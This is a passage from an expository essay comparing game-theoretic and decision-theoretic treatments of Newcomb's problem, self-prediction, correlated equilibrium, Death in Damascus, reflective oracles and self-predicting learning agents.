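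The result changes if the agent can randomise and the predictor sees only the odds. Let a be the probability that the agent takes both boxes. The predictor is right with probability 1 − a if it fills box B and with probability a if it doesn't, so it fills the box when a is below one half and is indifferent when a is exactly one half. With the box full, the agent's expected payoff is

$1,000,000 + $1,000 × a.

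The agent wants a to be as high as possible without losing the million. If the predictor fills the box when it is indifferent, the agent chooses a = ½ and expects $1,000,500. If the predictor leaves the box empty when it is indifferent, the agent has no best choice, because it can always do better by moving a little closer to ½. For example, it expects $1,000,490 with a = 0.49 and $1,000,499 with a = 0.499.

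The extra $500 is trivial, but the predictor in this solution is right only half the time, although the modeller set out to represent an excellent forecaster. Nozick avoided this in 1969 by stipulating that the predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to randomise. Under that rule, the agent goes back to one-boxing for $1,000,000.

Instead of penalising randomisation, one can change what the predictor sees. *How to formalize predictors*, another forum post, considers an agent that tosses a coin to decide. The predictor might learn the odds, the actual result, or an independent sample drawn with the same odds. The post prefers the sample. It rejects the odds because some predictors would then leave the agent with no optimal strategy. For example, if the predictor fills the box unless the agent is certain to take both, the agent gets $1,000,900 on average by taking both with probability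 0.9 and $1,000,990 with probability 0.99, but only $1,000 with probability 1. The post rejects the actual result because the predictor would have to foresee every source of randomness the agent might use.

The agent's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × (1 − a) + $1,000 × a whether the predictor has a sample or the actual result, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. The predictor's accuracy does differ between the two cases. If the agent tosses a fair coin, a predictor with a sample is right half the time, while one that foresees the result is always right.

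A commenter under the post doubted that the lack of an optimal strategy was a reason to reject a model, because a decision theory could still rank the options correctly even if none of them is best. That seems right about decision theory, but most solution concepts in game theory require each player to have a best response, so a game theorist has more reason to prefer the sample.

### A predictor that may or may not be informed

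Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, joins these two games into one. The predictor first puts an amount x in box B, either nothing or $1,000,000. The agent chooses without seeing it. The agent believes that with probability p the predictor will then observe the choice and adjust the contents to match, and that otherwise they will stay as they were. The expected payoffs are:

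- one box: (1 − p) × x + p × $1,000,000;
- both boxes: (1 − p) × x + $1,000.

The unknown x does not affect the comparison. The agent should take one box if p is at least 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. This agrees with the earlier condition that one-boxers earn more when r₁ + r₂ is greater than 1.001, because in Weber's game that sum is 1 + p.

Weber's game can also be written as a Bayesian game. We drop the predictor's first move and give the predictor two possible types, one that can respond to the agent's choice and one that has to move without knowing it. The agent assigns prior probability p to the informed type. A commenter on *Extensive-form games as a model of UDT* explains that, since Harsanyi, game theorists have treated types as assigned by "nature", an imaginary player with fixed probabilities. We don't need a new theory of rational choice to handle doubts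 about what a predictor can do.

But a two-boxer can easily reply that Weber's game lets the predictor change the contents after the agent has chosen, with probability p, and the original story rules that out. A CDT agent in Weber's game would also take one box when p is 0.001 or more, since its choice might cause the million to appear. Weber has therefore shown what to do only if you suspect a trick, as a real person facing this offer probably should, and not if you are sure that the boxes will stay as they are.

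Weber also criticises authors who assume a fixed accuracy, because accuracy in his game depends on the players' strategies. If p is below 0.001, the agent takes both boxes and the predictor, knowing p, leaves box B empty. If p is higher, the agent takes one box and the predictor fills it. The forecast is right with probability 1 in both cases, so an assumed accuracy of, say, 90% is inconsistent with equilibrium.

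### The forecast as a chance event

A modeller who wants to keep the 99% figure can treat the predictor as part of nature. Box B is full with probability 0.99 if the agent takes it alone and with probability 0.01 if the agent takes both boxes. This reproduces the EDT agent's expected payoffs of $990,000 for taking Box B alone and $11,000 for taking both. An agent who takes both with probability a expects $990,000 − $979,000 × a, so randomising never helps. The model needs no payoffs for the predictor, and it allows for wrong predictions.

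Two-boxers will object to the first step. In a game tree, the probabilities of a chance event can depend only on moves that come earlier in the tree. The contents of box B can therefore depend on the act only if the act comes before the chance event, and then the act influences the contents. If the chance event comes first, the box is full with the same probability q whichever act the agent chooses, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, as before. An ordinary game tree cannot represent a forecast that is already settled but has a different probability for each act the agent might still choose.

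### Wolpert and Benford's two Bayes nets

Wolpert and Benford think the whole paradox comes from this ambiguity. They analyse it with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of arrows between variables, together with the probability of each variable given the ones that point to it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the joint distribution, the probability of each combination of values.

Write y for the agent's act and g for the predictor's forecast. In the one-boxer's net, the joint distribution is

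P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y).

The agent sets P(y), and the predictor sets P(g | y), its chance of making each forecast given each act. In the two-boxer's net, the distribution is

P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g).

The agent still sets P(y), but the predictor sets P(g), which is the same whatever the agent does. In both nets the agent maximises expected payoff in the ordinary way. It takes one box in the first, if the predictor is accurate enough, and both boxes in the second.

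The two nets can't describe the same game. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate about each act and the agent takes both boxes with probability ¾. The forecast is "both" with probability 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.745. By Bayes' rule, the agent takes both boxes in 99.7% of the cases where the forecast is "both" and in only 2.9% of the cases where the forecast is "one". The act is therefore correlated with the forecast, but the two-boxer's net requires them to be independent. Both nets can hold only if the agent chooses one of the acts with certainty. Wolpert and Benford try three ways of merging the games. Two of them allow contradictions like this one, and the other is the two-boxer's game again. They conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" and that it has a single correct answer once the game is specified.

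They are right that game theory's principles don't conflict here. The dominance argument, like the student's argument against studying, works only if the probabilities are the same whatever the player chooses. A one-boxer who denies that this is true of the forecast breaks no rule of game theory.

Two of their other claims need qualifying. They call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant, by which they mean that the two nets are incompatible at almost any accuracy. Accuracy still matters to someone playing the one-boxer's game, who should switch to two-boxing if it falls below the 50.05% threshold. They also say that nothing changes if the "prediction" comes after the choice, even if the predictor just looks at what the agent did. That is true of the joint distribution, which doesn't represent the order of events. But a causal decision theorist would say that something important has changed,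 because the agent's act now causes the forecast.

The larger problem is that most two-boxers don't accept the Bayes net that Wolpert and Benford give them. A causal decision theorist can agree that the act and the forecast are correlated and still deny, as Joyce and Gibbard do with Twin, that the correlation is a reason to act. They would use the one-boxer's joint distribution to predict what people will win, but not to decide what to do.

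Wolpert and Benford say that they need no mathematical account of causality or free will. But they have to specify which distribution the agent is free to set and which stays fixed while the agent sets it, and causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about this. Wolpert and Benford's analysis therefore moves the dispute from which act the agent should choose to which game the agent is playing. This is useful because each side has to state its assumption, but the mathematics doesn't determine which game a person facing the boxes is playing.

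### Whether anyone can know a free choice

Others suspect that the story is incoherent even before anyone writes it as a game, because a choice can't be both free and known. Gilboa, in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, discusses the argument that identical rational players should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the example suggests that the standard ways of formalising knowledge and decision may be inconsistent, whether or not the argument works. He advises against formal models of choice that assume people know what they themselves will choose. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, draws on an analogy with the logic of truth to propose a related rule for rational agents. His principle of acyclicity blocks paradoxical reasoning in which an agent refers to its own choice, and he applies it to the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

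The difficulty is easy to see when the predictor is infallible and the agent learns the forecast. If the agent knows that the forecast is "both" and that forecasts are never wrong, it knows that it will take both boxes. It therefore believes that one-boxing is impossible, and has nothing to compare two-boxing with.

Newcomb's agent doesn't learn the forecast, though, and the predictor doesn't have to be infallible. Wolpert and Benford point out that Nozick asked only for high accuracy. *Decision Theories* suggests that the problem would look much the same with a 90% success rate, since one-boxing would be worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. Even at 60%, the figures are $600,000 and $401,000. Friends and salespeople guess our choices that well without making us doubt that we chose freely. Every combination of act and forecast remains possible, so the agent can consider each without contradiction.

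Game theory may be able to handle an infallible predictor too. Fourny (2014) defines a solution concept called perfect prediction equilibrium for games in which players move in turn. Finding this equilibrium is a fixed-point problem, because the players must all know the outcome in advance and still bring it about after taking that knowledge into account. Fourny proves that exactly one such equilibrium exists and that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. These results don't show that real people could be predicted perfectly, but they make it hard to argue that perfect prediction is inconsistent with every game-theoretic treatment.

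Part of the objection still holds. A modeller can't stipulate that a predictor is 99% accurate whatever the agent does and also let the agent use any strategy. If the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, a predictor that reads minds but can't foresee coin tosses will be right only half the time. The modeller has to limit the agent's strategies, give the predictor more information, or let its accuracy depend on the agent's strategy.

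### Decisions and the rules that produce them

The same difficulty arises without any coins if both boxes are transparent, so that the agent sees the contents before choosing. Suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take box B alone. If the agent follows the rule "take box B alone if it is empty, and take both if it is full", every forecast will be wrong.

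*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) traces the trouble to forecasting a decision that can itself depend on the forecast. It recommends making the forecast depend on the agent's decision rule instead. For example, the predictor could forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The contrary agent would take both boxes, so the predictor correctly leaves that box empty, and the agent takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

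A mechanised causal graph is a causal graph with an extra node for each variable, representing the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for the agent's decision is the decision rule, which is the same as the agent's policy in a problem with only one decision. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the rule to the decision and from the decision to the payoff. Arrows also run from the rule to the predictor's method, from the method to the forecast, and from the forecast to the payoff. No arrow runs from the decision to the forecast.

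One-boxers and two-boxers can both accept this graph, but they use it differently. Let D be the decision, R the rule and U the payoff.

- An EDT agent calculates E[U | D = d], its expected payoff given that it makes decision d. The decision is evidence about the rule, and therefore about the forecast, so the agent takes one box.
- A CDT agent calculates E[U | do(D = d)], where "do" means setting the decision from outside and cutting the arrow that runs into it from the rule. The decision then carries no information about the forecast, so the agent takes both.
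- An FDT agent calculates E[U | do(R = r)]. Changing the rule changes both the decision and the forecast, so the agent takes one box.

EDT and CDT agents also take account of anything they have observed, while MacDermott and colleagues' FDT agent does not. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where there is nothing relevant to observe, but it does when the boxes are transparent. An agent that sees the million learns nothing more about the forecast from its own decision, so the EDT agent takes both boxes, as the CDT agent does, while the FDT agent still takes only one.

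The graph also removes the conflict over timing. Wolpert and Benford note that, in conventional game theory, the one-boxer's reasoning requires a game in which the agent acts before the predictor, and that this contradicts the story. But the agent's rule can come first, the forecast second and the act third without contradiction. The commitment game is a reasonable model of Newcomb's problem if its first move is the adoption of a rule. The graph makes precise, but does not answer, the question of whether a person who is already looking at the boxes can still choose the rule, given that the predictor has already responded to it.

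MacDermott and colleagues also explain what data each theory would require. An EDT agent could watch similar people face the boxes and record what they chose and won. A CDT agent could run a randomised trial in which an experimenter, whose instructions the predictor can't foresee, tells each person how many boxes to take. With a 99% accurate predictor, the observed one-boxers would win $979,000 more on average than the two-boxers. In the trial, the people told to take both boxes would win $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead assigned rules before the predictor made its forecasts, the one-boxers would again be $979,000 ahead. All three results could be correct at once, since the studies measure different things.

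An agent could also use CDT to choose a rule instead of an act. MacDermott and colleagues find that this agent would take one box whether or not the boxes were transparent, without any new idea of causation, because its rule physically causes the forecast. The same agent defects against a twin with identical source code if changing its rule means changing only how the code runs on its own machine, since the twin's rule then stays the same. An FDT agent cooperates because it imagines the code running differently everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues call this logical causation and admit that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent would learn its effects.

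So a causal decision theorist can one-box in Newcomb's problem by changing what the model treats as the agent's choice. Cooperating with a twin also requires either treating one's choice as evidence or adopting a different account of what that choice controls.

### What each community takes for granted

Game theorists and proponents of the new decision theories also differ in what they settle first. *Decision Theories* lists criteria for a better theory than CDT, including simplicity, avoiding ad hoc rules and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A proponent who accepts this list starts with a recommendation and looks for a theory that yields it. A game theorist writes down the players, moves and payoffs first and accepts whatever the solution concept yields, and can get either answer to Newcomb's problem by writing down a different game. Philosophers usually keep the story fixed and argue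 about how to evaluate the acts in it.

| | Takes as given | Lets the agent choose | Counts as a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | Players, payoffs, order of moves, and who observes what | A strategy, and a commitment if the game includes one | A set of strategies that are best responses to one another, often with further conditions such as subgame perfection |
| Causal and evidential decision theorists | The story, including the predictor's accuracy | One act, at the time of choosing | The act with the highest expected value, calculated from its causal effects (CDT) or conditional on its being chosen (EDT) |
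| Proponents of the new decision theories | The story, and how other agents' forecasts or choices depend on the agent's reasoning | The output of its decision procedure, or a whole policy | The output or policy with the best expected result once everything that depends on it has changed too |

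## Whether a player can have beliefs about its own choice

An agent that reasons about a predictor must reason about beliefs about itself, and some critics doubt that game theory's models can represent this. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out that classical game theory treats players as special, because a modeller has to list them separately from everything else, although in the real world players are as ordinary a part of their surroundings as rocks or clouds.

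### Beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists have faced one problem of self-reference since the 1960s. To choose a price, the seller needs beliefs about whether the buyer is keen. If the buyer's response depends on what he thinks she believes, she also needs beliefs about his beliefs, then beliefs about his beliefs about hers, and so on without end.

Harsanyi's types make it unnecessary to write all this out. Suppose the seller has paid for a market survey, which came out good or bad, and only she has seen it. The prior is:

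| | Buyer is keen | Buyer is casual |
|---|---|---|
| Survey is good | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Survey is bad | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A seller with a good survey thinks the buyer is keen with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A keen buyer thinks the survey is good with probability 0.8. The buyer therefore gives probability 0.8 to the seller being 80% confident that he is keen, and 0.2 to her being 20% confident. She can work this out too, and each further level of beliefs requires applying Bayes' rule once more to the same four numbers.

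In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed how general this method is by constructing a set of types that covers every coherent hierarchy of beliefs, meaning one in which beliefs at different levels don't contradict each other. So the regress is no obstacle to modelling players who think about each other's thinking.

But a player's type ordinarily includes no probability for the player's own act. The seller has a probability that the buyer is keen and, given his strategy, a probability that he would accept $9, but no probability that she will ask $9.

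### Arguments about predicting oneself

Some philosophers think this omission is correct. Isaac Levi says that "deliberation crowds out prediction". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that while an agent is still deciding, she has no degrees of belief about what she will do, and he rejects both Jeffrey's evidential theory and Joyce's causal theory because they allow such beliefs. The worry resembles the one about an agent that knows an infallible forecast. If I am sure that I will act rationally and only one act is rational, I should give the others probability zero, which leaves nothing to choose between.

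Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that decision models should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. One argument for this view is that Bayesians often measure a person's probability for an event by the odds at which she would bet on it, and this method fails if she controls the event. Suppose walking home is worth $2 more to me than taking the bus. Someone offers me a bet that pays $5 if I take the bus and costs me $50 if I walk. I accept, take the bus and come out $3 ahead. Normally, only a person who thought the event at least 91% likely would accept those odds (50/55 = 0.91). But I would accept them even if I had been almost certain that I would walk, and even if the penalty were $5,000.

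The other argument is that these probabilities have no use. When I choose between walking and taking the bus, I compare what each would lead to, and how likely I am to do either doesn't affect the comparison.

Joyce accepts that betting is a bad way to measure an agent's probabilities for her own acts but denies that this shows they don't exist. A thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid it measures, but the liquid still has a temperature. He also points out that CDT can do without these probabilities, unlike EDT, whose conditional probabilities have the form P(S and A)/P(A), where S is a state and A is the agent's own act. On Joyce's view, a free agent may set her probabilities for her acts without following her past record. Someone who has always ordered chocolate can be confident that she will order vanilla today, because her decision to order it is itself new evidence. In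 2002, Wlodek Rabinowicz concluded that neither the argument from betting nor the argument from uselessness shows that deliberation excludes self-prediction.

The argument from uselessness seems the weaker of the two. It works for the walk home, where nothing else depends on my choice or is correlated with it. But a person facing a predictor may want to know how likely each forecast is. If the forecast is correlated with her choice, she can't calculate this without estimating what she will choose.

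### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gave probabilities to everything in a game, including each player's own act. His model has a finite set of states of the world, each of which settles everything that any player might be uncertain about, including what every player does. Each player has a prior over the states and receives information that rules some of them out. Players always know their own acts. A player is rational at a state if no other act would have a higher expected payoff, given the player's information at that state.

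Aumann also assumes a common prior, so the players all start with the same probabilities and differ later only because they have learned different things. He proves that if players with a common prior are rational at every state, the joint distribution of their acts is a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from the choice assigned to it.

Aumann includes each player's choice in the state of the world, which may seem odd if the players choose freely. He replies that the model describes the game from the viewpoint of an outside observer who doesn't know what they will choose. The players need this viewpoint too. To work out what the others expect of her, a player has to consider acts she knows she won't choose, because the others don't know she has ruled them out.

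For two players, let p(j, k) be the probability that the first plays j and the second plays k, and let u(j, k) be the first player's payoff. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every pair of acts j and q,

Σ p(j, k) · [u(j, k) − u(q, k)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the second player's acts k, and if the matching condition holds for the second player. The proof takes only a few lines. Whenever the first player's information leads her to choose j, her expected payoff from j is at least as high as from q. Averaging over all the states at which she chooses j gives the inequality.

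Aumann illustrates correlated equilibrium with the game of chicken. Two drivers approach each other, and each can give way or drive on.

| | Other gives way | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Drive on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each combination except the crash has probability 1/3. A driver whose information leads her to give way thinks the other driver is equally likely to give way or drive on. She expects 4 from giving way and 3.5 from driving on, so she gives way. A driver whose information leads her to drive on knows that the other will give way, so she gets 7 from driving on and would get 6 from giving way. Each driver gets 5 on average. The three Nash equilibria give the drivers 7 and 2, 2 and 7, or 4⅔ each, and no lottery over these gives both drivers 5.

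The theorem derives an equilibrium from only Bayesian rationality and a common prior, but it doesn't settle Harsanyi's dispute with Kadane and Larkey, because the result depends heavily on the common prior. In Spohn's three-by-three game, Charlie could defend playing Bottom with a circle of beliefs in which nobody makes a mistake. The only correlated equilibrium of that game is Top for Charlie and Left for Lucy because, as Aumann notes, correlated equilibria of two-person zero-sum games always consist of optimal strategies. So Charlie's reasons for playing Bottom are compatible with common knowledge of rationality, but not if the players also have a common prior.

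Aumann shows that if players have different priors, both can expect to win a zero-sum game while being rational given their beliefs. In his example, one player should win 1 from the other, but each expects to win 3. He defends common priors by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

Hédoin's *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (2016) calls the common prior assumption controversial, and Frahm's *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* (2016) denies that Bayesian rationality leads unavoidably to correlated equilibrium. Brandenburger and Dekel's *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (1987) starts from common knowledge of rationality alone and derives a weaker concept, correlated rationalizability. It shows that this concept is equivalent to a refinement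 of subjective correlated equilibrium, which allows players to have different priors. Their approach is probably the better starting point for someone who wants to know what rationality by itself requires.

### The same test under another name

Richard Jeffrey had already proposed a way for an agent to use beliefs about its own decision. The agent imagines that it has finally decided on an act and updates its probabilities on that fact. Jeffrey called the decision ratifiable if the chosen act has the highest expected value under the updated probabilities.

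This is Aumann's inequality in different words. If the first player decides on j, her probability that the other plays k becomes p(j, k) divided by the total probability of j. Ratifiability requires that, with these probabilities, performing j be at least as good as performing any alternative q:

Σ p(k | j) · u(j, k) ≥ Σ p(k | j) · u(q, k).

Multiplying both sides by the probability of j and rearranging gives the inequality above. The match depends on the assumption that once the player has decided on j, switching to q at the last moment would tell her nothing more about the other player. Under this assumption, making a decision gives her evidence about the other player, but carrying it out adds none.

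In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other gets 0. Taking j as "cooperate" and q as "defect", the inequality becomes

p(C, C) · (2 − 6) + p(C, D) · (0 − 1) ≥ 0.

Neither term can be positive, so both probabilities must be zero. The same reasoning for the other player shows that p(D, C) is zero, which leaves only mutual defection. Aumann's condition also rules out tossing a coin to decide which player defects while the other cooperates. This would give each player 3 on average, but the player chosen to cooperate would rather defect.

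The result is the same for perfect twins. Suppose p(C, C) and p(D, D) are both one half, so that each player's choice reveals the other's. A player who has decided to cooperate is certain that her twin will cooperate, so she sees that defecting would bring her 6 instead of 2. An EDT agent instead compares the 2 it expects from cooperating with the 1 it expects from defecting, and cooperates. EDT uses p(k | j) to evaluate one act and p(k | q) to evaluate the other, whereas the ratifiability test uses p(k | j) for both.

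Aumann's model can therefore represent twins, along with any other correlation between the players' choices. It rules out cooperation between the twins only because of its test of rationality. The criticism that game theory assumes independent choices applies to Nash equilibrium but not to correlated equilibrium, though both rule out the twins' cooperation.

The ratifiability test also avoids a difficulty with EDT because it doesn't use probabilities conditional on q. These may be undefined after the player decides on j, since the player then gives q probability zero.

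### Death in Damascus

In some problems no act is ratifiable. In Gibbard and Harper's example, taken from a story, a man in Damascus knows that Death will come for him at midnight. He can stay or go to Aleppo, and he survives if he and Death are in different cities. Death is good at predicting where people will be.

As a game, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, it looks like this:

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
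|---|---|---|
| Man stays in Damascus | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Man goes to Aleppo | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

In every outcome, one player would have done better in the other city, so the game has no equilibrium in which both choose a city for certain. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each city with probability one half. This is also the only correlated equilibrium.

That equilibrium leaves out Death's skill at prediction, just as the equilibrium in which Newcomb's agent randomises leaves out the predictor's. Suppose Death is right 90% of the time about either destination. If the man decides on Aleppo, he expects to survive with probability 0.1 if he goes and 0.9 if he stays, so his decision isn't ratifiable. Neither is a decision to stay. Aumann's model can include a Death who is right more than half the time, but the man is then irrational in at least one state, whatever he does.

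A CDT agent in this position needs a probability for its own act. If the man thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability x, he should expect Death to be there with probability 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x. Going to Aleppo is then worth 0.9 − 0.8x and staying is worth 0.1 + 0.8x. The more confident he is that he will go, the better staying looks, and the two options are worth the same only at x = ½.

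Skyrms treats deliberation as a process that changes x. The agent starts with some probability for each act, calculates what each act is worth given those probabilities, and shifts probability towards the acts that look better than its current mixture. This changes its estimate of where Death will be, so it calculates again. One rule Skyrms used comes from Nash's proof that equilibria exist. The agent adds to each act's probability that act's advantage, if any, over the current mixture, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

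Suppose the man begins by leaning towards Aleppo, with x = 0.8. Aleppo is worth 0.26 and Damascus 0.74, while his mixture is worth 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.356. Damascus is better than the mixture by 0.384, so the probability of Damascus rises from 0.2 to (0.2 + 0.384)/1.384 = 0.42, and x falls to 0.58. In the next rounds x falls to 0.54 and then 0.52, approaching one half. At that fixed point neither act looks better than the mixture, so he has no reason to change his mind.

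He still has to go somewhere, though. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce agree that deliberation can rationally end in a probability for each act instead of a decision, and that the man may regret whichever act follows. Only Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the act's rationality. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should end in a choice.

A coin would help if Death can't foresee how it lands. The man would survive half the time, against a tenth of the time if he picked a city himself, and his decision to toss it would be ratifiable. He strictly prefers the coin because Death can foresee his choice of city but not the result of the toss. In an ordinary game, a player in equilibrium is indifferent between randomising and simply choosing one of the acts, so has no such reason to randomise. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen describe this as the usual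 puzzle about mixed strategies. Aumann avoids it by treating the probabilities in an equilibrium as other players' uncertainty about a person who has made a definite choice.

Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares proposed FDT for unstable problems of this kind. An FDT agent expects to meet Death nine times in ten whichever city it chooses, so if travel costs anything, it stays in Damascus. A CDT agent may still go to Aleppo. If it minds the cost of the trip as much as a 0.2 drop in its chance of survival, its deliberation settles on a probability x of going to Aleppo where 0.7 − 0.8x = 0.1 + 0.8x, or x = 0.375. It has a 37.5% chance of paying for a trip that makes it no safer on average.

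### Players that are programs

So far the players' beliefs have been given as part of the model. A program has to compute its beliefs, and this causes problems when its opponent is equally complex. Fallenstein and colleagues consider matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and the first wins if they match. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's code. If each could predict the other, the first would show the same side as the second, and the second would show the opposite side from the first, which is impossible. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, each simulates the other simulating itself, and neither finishes.

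Fallenstein and colleagues solve the problem with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, a black box that programs can query. Given a program M and a number p, the oracle returns 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may choose its answer at random. M can also query the oracle, so a program can use it to learn about programs as powerful as itself.

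Random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers every such question consistently.

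They then build agents that follow CDT. Each agent has a program describing its world, including any other agents, with a slot for the agent's own act. To evaluate an act, the agent puts it in the slot and leaves the rest unchanged. If there are two acts, 0 and 1, and utilities lie between 0 and 1, it considers a test program E that returns 1 with probability

½ · [1 + (utility of act 1) − (utility of act 0)].

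E returns 1 with probability above one half exactly when act 1 is better on average. The agent asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half, and takes the act that matches the answer.

In matching pennies, let heads be act 1, and let g and h be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The first player's test program returns 1 with probability h, and the second player's returns 1 with probability 1 − g. If h were above one half, the oracle's answer would make the first player show heads, so g would be 1 and the second player's test program would never return 1. The oracle's answer would then make the second player show tails, so h would be 0, which is a contradiction. A value of h below one half also leads to a contradiction. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players show heads half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium.

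Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds for any finite game played once with simultaneous moves. The agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions consistently, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some oracle. Each agent treats the other as part of its surroundings and maximises expected utility, without having to assume that the other is playing an equilibrium strategy.

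Ordinary game theory can therefore handle self-reference, at least for idealised agents. But the oracle determines which equilibrium they play, and game theorists have always found equilibrium selection hard to explain. In the deer hunt, one oracle makes both hunters chase the deer and another makes both chase hares, and nothing in the agents' reasoning determines which oracle they have. The oracle also doesn't help copies cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. When an agent considers defecting, it changes only its own action and holds its copy's action fixed, so defection always looks better.

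### Learning to predict players like oneself

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proposed that players could learn from experience to predict each other accurately. They showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to what the others are actually doing. This condition is difficult to meet, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), because the players need a class of possible strategies that also contains their own best responses to their beliefs about that class.

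Kalai and Lehrer give a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some round t or until anybody defects, and then defects forever. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies will defect forever after any defection, because the opponent will too. Before that, she may expect the opponent to stop cooperating in round 20 and so plan to stop in round 19. Her best response is in the class whatever her prior over these strategies.

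Larger classes are much harder to find. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why one can't just add the missing strategies. If Ann's best response isn't among the strategies Bob considers, we can add it to his list. This changes his beliefs and perhaps his best response, which may now be missing from Ann's list. Adding it to her list can change her best response, so the problem can recur. The players can't consider every possible strategy either, because there are too many for a useful prior. Several impossibility results followed Kalai and Lehrer's paper.

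Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem by using reflective oracles. Their class consists of all the strategies that a program can compute with one such oracle. It contains every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. In a repeated game with known rules, Bayesian players who use these priors converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Players who don't know the rules can still converge by Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

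The result is less fanciful than the word "oracle" suggests, because an ordinary computer can approximate these strategies as closely as one likes, though it can't tell when its approximation is good enough. The assumption that all the players consult the same oracle is harder to accept. It gives them a shared way to resolve their circular predictions before play starts, and strangers who built their programs separately would have no obvious reason to have such a method in common.

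### Agents that learn about themselves

These players learn about one another, but an agent can also learn to predict itself. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has beliefs about which policy it is running. It picks the act that looks best, assuming that its later choices will match its predictions. If those predictions are accurate, it doesn't need to plan every future move. Wyeth and colleagues used their oracle to build a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent.

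Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. The agent described by Meulemans and colleagues combines them by assigning probabilities to "universes", each of which describes how the agent and everything else behave. After choosing an act, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, as it would after any observation, so its own choice can be evidence about other agents.

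For example, suppose the agent is about to play Aumann's prisoner's dilemma and considers three universes. In one, both players cooperate (probability 0.45). In another, both defect (0.45). In the third, each tosses a fair coin (0.10). If the agent conditions on cooperating, the probability of the first universe rises to 0.9 and that of the third stays at 0.1. The other player then cooperates with probability 0.95, so cooperating is worth 1.9. If the agent conditions on defecting, the other player cooperates with probability 0.05, so defecting is worth 1.25. An agent that reasons causally would leave the three probabilities as they were. It would expect the other player to cooperate with probability one half whatever it did, so cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 3.5.

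Both calculations start from the same beliefs about the agent's own act. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential one, partly because it gives agents more ways to cooperate and partly because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions. They prove that agents whose priors contain a grain of truth converge approximately to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with others' choices, and twins can cooperate.

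The agent must never become certain of its own behaviour, because it can't condition on an act to which it gives probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty": every possible history keeps a positive probability. They note that it is enough to include one universe in which everything happens at random.

The coin-tossing universe is enough to make the calculation possible, but the answer may then depend on that one universe. Suppose both players in the example cooperate in the first round, which rules out the universe in which both defect. If the agent considers defecting in the second round, only the coin-tossing universe fits, so it expects the other player to cooperate half the time. Defecting is worth 3.5 and cooperating about 1.97, so the agent defects. It would go on cooperating if it had given enough weight to universes in which both players cooperate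 once and then both defect.

In the most ambitious design by Meulemans and colleagues, agents have a prior that favours simpler universes, and a universe is simpler to describe if two agents in it run the same program than if they run different ones. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of the world. But the proof guarantees only that this information is more than zero, and twins need the correlation between them to stay strong for acts they have never tried if they are to keep cooperating.

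## Choosing an act or choosing a policy

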